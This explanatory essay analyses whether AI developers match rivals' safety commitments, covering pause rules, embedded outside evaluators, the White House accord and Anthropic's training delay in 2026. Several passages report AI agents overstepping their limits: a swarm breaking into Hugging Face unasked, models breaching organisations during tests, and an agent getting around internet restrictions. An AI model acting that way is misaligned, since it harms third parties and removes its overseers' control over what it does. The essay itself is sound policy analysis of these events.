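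Patell and Guest think continuing diplomacy can help with the type shift problem, because each meeting gives fresh evidence of what the current government wants. This is an advantage over a single promise, and a November meeting would supply a little such evidence. If either side used the channel to report a serious accident that the other hadn't discovered, it would be giving up information it had reason to hide, and the other side could check at least part of the report for itself.

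## Whether AI developers respond to each other's safety commitments

When an AI developer makes a safety commitment, its competitors might match it, either because they have less reason to fear a reckless rival or because customers and recruits start to expect the same of them. Or they might conclude that the developer is about to fall behind, and speed up to take advantage.

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield describe five conditions that make companies more likely to match each other's safety commitments. They treat safety as a collective action problem, in which companies may all want to be careful but be unable to do so if their rivals are not. The five conditions correspond to the quantities in the full game of Chicken, where q is the chance that the rival races.

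| Condition | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | q is lower | Evaluators confirm that the rival takes precautions |
| Shared upside | Being careful together (R) is worth more | Customers trust the whole industry |
| Low exposure | Being careful while the rival races (S) does less harm | The precaution is cheap |
| Low advantage | Racing against a careful rival (T) is worth less | Customers avoid a careless company |
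| Shared downside | Racing against each other (P) does more harm | One company's accident brings restrictions on all |

The last four conditions always make caution more attractive. Trusting a rival to be careful can make caution more attractive to a developer that prefers mutual caution, but less attractive to one that would rather beat a careful rival.

### Why cheap commitments spread

Suppose that a developer loses 1 unit of value by hosting outside evaluators, and loses 3 units, in recruits and goodwill, if it is the only large developer without them. It will host evaluators if its rivals do. Holding back a model might lose it 20 units, while refusing to do so would still lose it only 3, so it won't match rivals that hold theirs back. Commitments should therefore spread more easily when they require less sacrifice.

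Commitments that require little sacrifice are also the easiest to fake. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) uses "beneficence signalling" for all the ways developers indicate that their technology and methods are good for society. Observers learn nothing from a statement of ethical principles unless companies that make such statements behave better than those that don't. Developers can send some signals without changing much, but signals that require large sacrifices may be incompatible with staying competitive. Once people start rewarding a signal, developers also have a reason to produce it instead of the conduct it was supposed to indicate. The paper offers a framework and doesn't measure how often companies do this.

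Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, thinks competitors copy good conduct. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he says that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top", and concedes that it works best for a leading company, whose lead also speeds up the whole field.

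Amodei's evidence is his own recollection, and he has an interest in the conclusion. Mowshowitz adds in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that candidates may cite the practice to please Anthropic as their new employer, which would lead other companies to overestimate the practice's importance. Even if Amodei is right, the mechanism doesn't depend on anyone finding Anthropic's commitment credible, because a competitor that doubted the commitment might still copy the practice to stop losing engineers.

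### Rules that depend on rivals

Companies' written safety rules give some evidence of how they expect to act if a competitor is less careful. Since April 2025, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which sets the safeguards it requires for dangerous capabilities, has said that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may do this only if it confirms that the danger has changed, judges that the adjustment won't meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm, announces the adjustment publicly, and keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

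This exception requires evidence about both a rival's capability and its safety conduct, so it isn't triggered by a powerful but well-guarded system or a weak one without safeguards. The requirement to stay more protective than the rival also limits how far standards can fall. Suppose two developers have safeguards that rate 10, each has this exception, and a third releases a dangerous system with safeguards that rate 4. The first two could lower theirs to 5, but couldn't then undercut each other. One careless company could still lower the standard for everyone if the other conditions allowed it.

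Anthropic made pausing conditional on its lead in capability. Its Responsible Scaling Policy had included a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The version that took effect in February 2026 dropped that pledge, and Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Even a careful rival could therefore remove the obligation to pause by being close behind. Anthropic would also have to estimate its lead over models that its rivals hadn't released.

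In June 2026 Anthropic made another conditional pledge, this one dependent on its rivals' conduct. *Same Song, New Ticker*, in the critic's newsletter Tech Trenches, describes it as a promise to slow down only if every rival did the same, and predicts that Anthropic will never have to keep it. Some scepticism is reasonable, because if five rivals each had an independent 70 per cent chance of joining, the chance of all five joining would be only about 17 per cent.

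Developers could avoid some of this guesswork by agreeing on a trigger in advance. *Coordinated Pausing* describes four such schemes. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, agree collectively to pause under certain conditions, let one auditor test all their models and pause if any model failed, or be required by law to test and pause. With a shared auditor, a developer would not have to judge its own lead or rely on rivals' accounts of their own safeguards.

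In a simultaneous exchange, neither side has to go first, which also helps. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's publicly released models and then published the results. The exchange revealed little secret information, so it is weaker evidence of how they would handle an agreement that required significant sacrifices.

### From the July attack to the White House accord

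In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. In response, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning (the stage in which a model learns by trial and reward) for two weeks. *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published in September, says that the company kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

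On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. On 31 August, it reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had stopped external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Anthropic and OpenAI each had recent breaches to investigate, so the similar timing doesn't show that Anthropic was copying OpenAI.

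On 12 September, Amodei (2026) called for the whole AI industry to improve capabilities more slowly in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which links to an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". His reasons were that AI was increasingly speeding up AI research and that a more capable swarm that behaved as badly as the one in July could do catastrophic damage. His plan had three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, coordination between companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments.

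Anthropic committed only to the first step, the evaluators. The second step, limiting the pace of development, depended on competitors. It also depended in part on government support, because some forms of coordination between companies raise legal problems. Amodei said that pacing did not mean halting training.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed the same day and promised that OpenAI would also give evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. But Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan. Musk later said that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public.

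Three days after the essay, Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry didn't need a general slowdown, but he also said that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Counting public endorsements would therefore miss companies that reject a rival's call for restraint but still delay a product.

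OpenAI paused again later in September, after an agent in training got around its internet restrictions. It said it would stop other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they could operate tools. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. The reported reason in both cases was the behaviour of OpenAI's own systems, not Anthropic's promises.

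On 29 September Donald Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covered internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. Meta's signature shows that a company could accept outside assessment without agreeing to slow its AI development.

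### What the evaluators could see by December

On 15 October, 33 days after Amodei's promise, Anthropic announced that it had started giving employee-like access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says this followed from both the September commitment and the accord. OpenAI took 65 days to sign agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

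The table compares Anthropic's terms for METR with OpenAI's terms for Apollo. Anthropic's terms come from CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Most of OpenAI's terms come from Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and the rest come from Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

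| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Company hardware, office space and internal systems, roughly as Anthropic's own risk assessors have | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems |
| Main limits | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo can interview, and can withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |
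| Publication | No company veto; METR can publicly question redactions | OpenAI can't ask for redactions just because a finding is unfavourable, but findings from staff interviews need its confirmation or independent evidence |

Anthropic came closer to keeping its promise, at least with METR. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access than METR, and those on the lowest of its three tiers need its approval to publish. CNA also notes that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over publication, and that Anthropic became more open during the negotiations.

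OpenAI's other agreements are narrower still. Transluce can use only the models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. METR can set its own priorities, but only within one large training run. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal messages.

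These restrictions weaken the check most when employees know about a problem that the documents don't mention. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. The agreements still went further than what OpenAI had allowed in August, when three outside researchers investigating the Hugging Face attack had a total of six days on site.

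When OpenAI announced the agreements, it linked them to the White House accord. Mowshowitz argues that they plausibly satisfy the accord but not Altman's promise, which OpenAI did not mention. If so, the accord may have made the stronger promise easier to abandon, because it gave OpenAI a lower standard that it could still claim to have met.

### A delay that outsiders can't check

Anthropic's commitment required the greatest sacrifice of any made that autumn. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January 2027. Pretraining is the long, expensive stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities from a huge body of data. Anthropic delayed it to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment, meaning how well the model's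 behaviour fits its developers' intentions. Amodei said that no security incident had caused the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

He called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are seldom more than a few months apart. It would have halved a three-month lead, although Anthropic recovered some of the lost time by continuing smaller research projects. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) adds that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others, which is harder to undo than a delay.

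The delay also seems to have gone beyond Anthropic's written policy, which requires a pause only when the company has a significant lead. That rule would seldom apply if American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic slowed down anyway, which is better evidence of its willingness to do so than the policy is.

Outsiders can't easily confirm the delay because the original November date was private. Tech Trenches makes this complaint but also provides the best evidence that the delay was real. Anthropic's prospectus for its stock market listing, filed on 26 October, had already disclosed a delay of more than a month as a risk to investors. A false statement in a prospectus can have legal consequences, so the filing constrains the company in a way that an essay doesn't.

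When a newly trained model advances the frontier, Anthropic also began waiting 14 days before using it for research aimed at making later models more capable. Safety and security work is exempt, and the company decides what counts. Amodei wants Congress to require all leading developers to wait 60 to 90 days. The rough ratings below compare these steps with the earlier ones.

| Step | Cost to the company | How easily it could reverse the step | Outside verification |
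|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August training pause | Moderate | Easily | Weak |
| OpenAI shelving GPT-6.1 Astra | High, if customers wanted it | Easily, by releasing it | Strong for the missing release, weak for the reason |
| Promising embedded evaluators | Low | Easily | Anyone could compare the promise with later terms |
| Giving evaluators access | Moderate | Fairly easily | Strong for METR at Anthropic, partial at OpenAI |
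| Signing the White House accord | Low | Easily | Depends on the auditor and its access |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | High | It could start early, but can't recover lost weeks | Weak, apart from the prospectus |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Low to moderate | Easily | None described |

Competitors could also see that Anthropic was not moving slowly. METR had spent August to October reviewing the company's internal data in a separate project. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR found Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier. The estimate is uncertain, ranging from roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate, and Anthropic redacted much of the most informative evidence.

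The review ended before the delay could have had much effect, so it doesn't show that the promise of pacing was false. But a developer that worked at double its old speed for a year, except for six weeks when it stopped completely, would still do as much work as it used to do in 92 weeks. Rivals could believe that Anthropic sincerely meant to slow down and still feel they had to hurry.

### How companies kept earlier promises

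In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani scored the public conduct of 16 companies against eight voluntary commitments to the White House dating from 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was a little over half. On the commitment to protect model weights, the average was 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero.

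A company that guarded its weights well but published nothing about it would also have scored zero, so the study measures disclosure as much as compliance. Disclosure matters here because competitors can't respond to precautions they can't see, and protecting weights was one of Anthropic's main reasons for the November delay.

A company may also dispute whether a commitment applies yet. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR read its November report as showing that Anthropic had already crossed a "dramatic acceleration" threshold in the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company would publish its own analysis. Cotra's reading isn't an official finding, but it shows why even a precise threshold needs someone independent to decide when a developer has crossed it.

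Published risk assessments have a similar weakness. Mowshowitz supports requiring them but doubts that a rule could stop a determined company from gaming them. He notes that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for California's AI safety law alongside the policy it treats as its real one. Having two documents makes it harder for a competitor to know which one governs the company's conduct, though it doesn't prove bad faith, since a legal minimum and an internal standard can reasonably differ.

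### Copying a rival or reacting to the same events

Altman's evaluator pledge is the clearest case of one company matching another. He made it on 12 September, the day Amodei's essay was published, repeated Amodei's idea of employee-like access, and said by name that he agreed with him. If OpenAI had been equally likely to announce such a policy on any day between Hugging Face's disclosure of the attack on 16 July and the end of the year, the chance of the announcement falling on that day would have been below 1 per cent. The essay almost certainly affected the pledge's timing and wording.

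OpenAI might have acted anyway. Altman said pacing had been a main topic of discussion at OpenAI "in recent weeks", and the company had already brought in outside researchers after the July attack. Amodei had also been moving in this direction before the attack. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes his June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, as calling for mandatory outside testing and a government power to block dangerous models. The attack may still have made competitors more willing to listen.

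Government pressure explains more of what followed. OpenAI cited the accord when it signed with the four assessors, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that California sued the company that same week, alleging 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. The lawsuit probably didn't lead to the agreements, which must have taken longer to negotiate, but OpenAI had been under scrutiny for months.

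Public relations could also explain some of these commitments. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November and announced its training delay eleven days later. The shares rose about 7 per cent on the day of the announcement, but index funds had to buy them at the close, so the rise doesn't show what investors thought of the delay. If a safety commitment raised a company's market value, a company that didn't care about safety would have the same reason to make it, and the signal would fail the separation condition.

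Private lobbying may be more revealing than public statements, because a company doesn't intend the public to see it. A draft bill that Anthropic had promoted in Congress leaked in October. According to Tech Trenches, it would have let a court halt a model only over an imminent risk of more than a billion dollars in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. In November Amodei publicly asked for much broader powers. He may have changed his mind, or the draft may have reflected what Anthropic thought Congress would pass, but a rival would still have reason to take the public position less literally.

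OpenAI responded differently to the training delay than to the evaluator pledge. A few hours after Amodei's November essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed adjustable limits on how far AI could surpass people. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that they also wanted common safety rules, because a cautious company would otherwise lose to less careful competitors. They set no threshold or timetable and did not say who would enforce the limits.

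Askell, Brundage and Hadfield call this worry exposure, and OpenAI responded to it by asking for rules that would bind everyone. It also promised to regularly publish figures for perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. These figures could help rivals see whether OpenAI was keeping to an agreed pace, which is harder to sustain when progress is hidden. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that comparisons between laboratories would be difficult because they calculate perplexity differently.

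### Safety moves and model releases

Google announced Bard about ten weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT and opened it to the public about sixteen weeks after that release. OpenAI matched Anthropic's evaluator pledge within a day but took just over nine weeks to sign its more limited agreements. OpenAI was therefore quicker both to announce a response and to act on it. But Bard exposed Google to ridicule and expense, while OpenAI kept control over much of what its evaluators could see.

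Two cases can't establish a general rate, and most releases are poor evidence that a developer was reacting to anything. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the September essay, but it must have been preparing the model for months. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile and not very reliable source, reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Google had announced the first Gemini 4 model in September, before Anthropic disclosed its delay. The releases suggest that Google kept competing even though the head of Google DeepMind supported pacing, but they don't show that Google was exploiting Anthropic's restraint.

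Amodei has said that Anthropic probably lost "a significant chunk" of a lead of several months by keeping an earlier model, Mythos, from general release between February and June 2026. This loss does not by itself support the prediction that rivals take advantage of a careful company, because a rival that keeps going at its old speed will gain on a company that waits without reacting to it. If Anthropic is four months ahead and waits for two, a rival that changes nothing will be two months behind at the end. Only a smaller gap would suggest that the rival had sped up.

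The same calculation could in principle test how competitors responded to the pretraining delay. They have known about it since the October prospectus, so any that were exploiting it should since then have brought forward their own training runs or moved staff from safety work to capabilities. Those schedules are as private as Anthropic's was, so for now only the companies and the evaluators they give access to could check.
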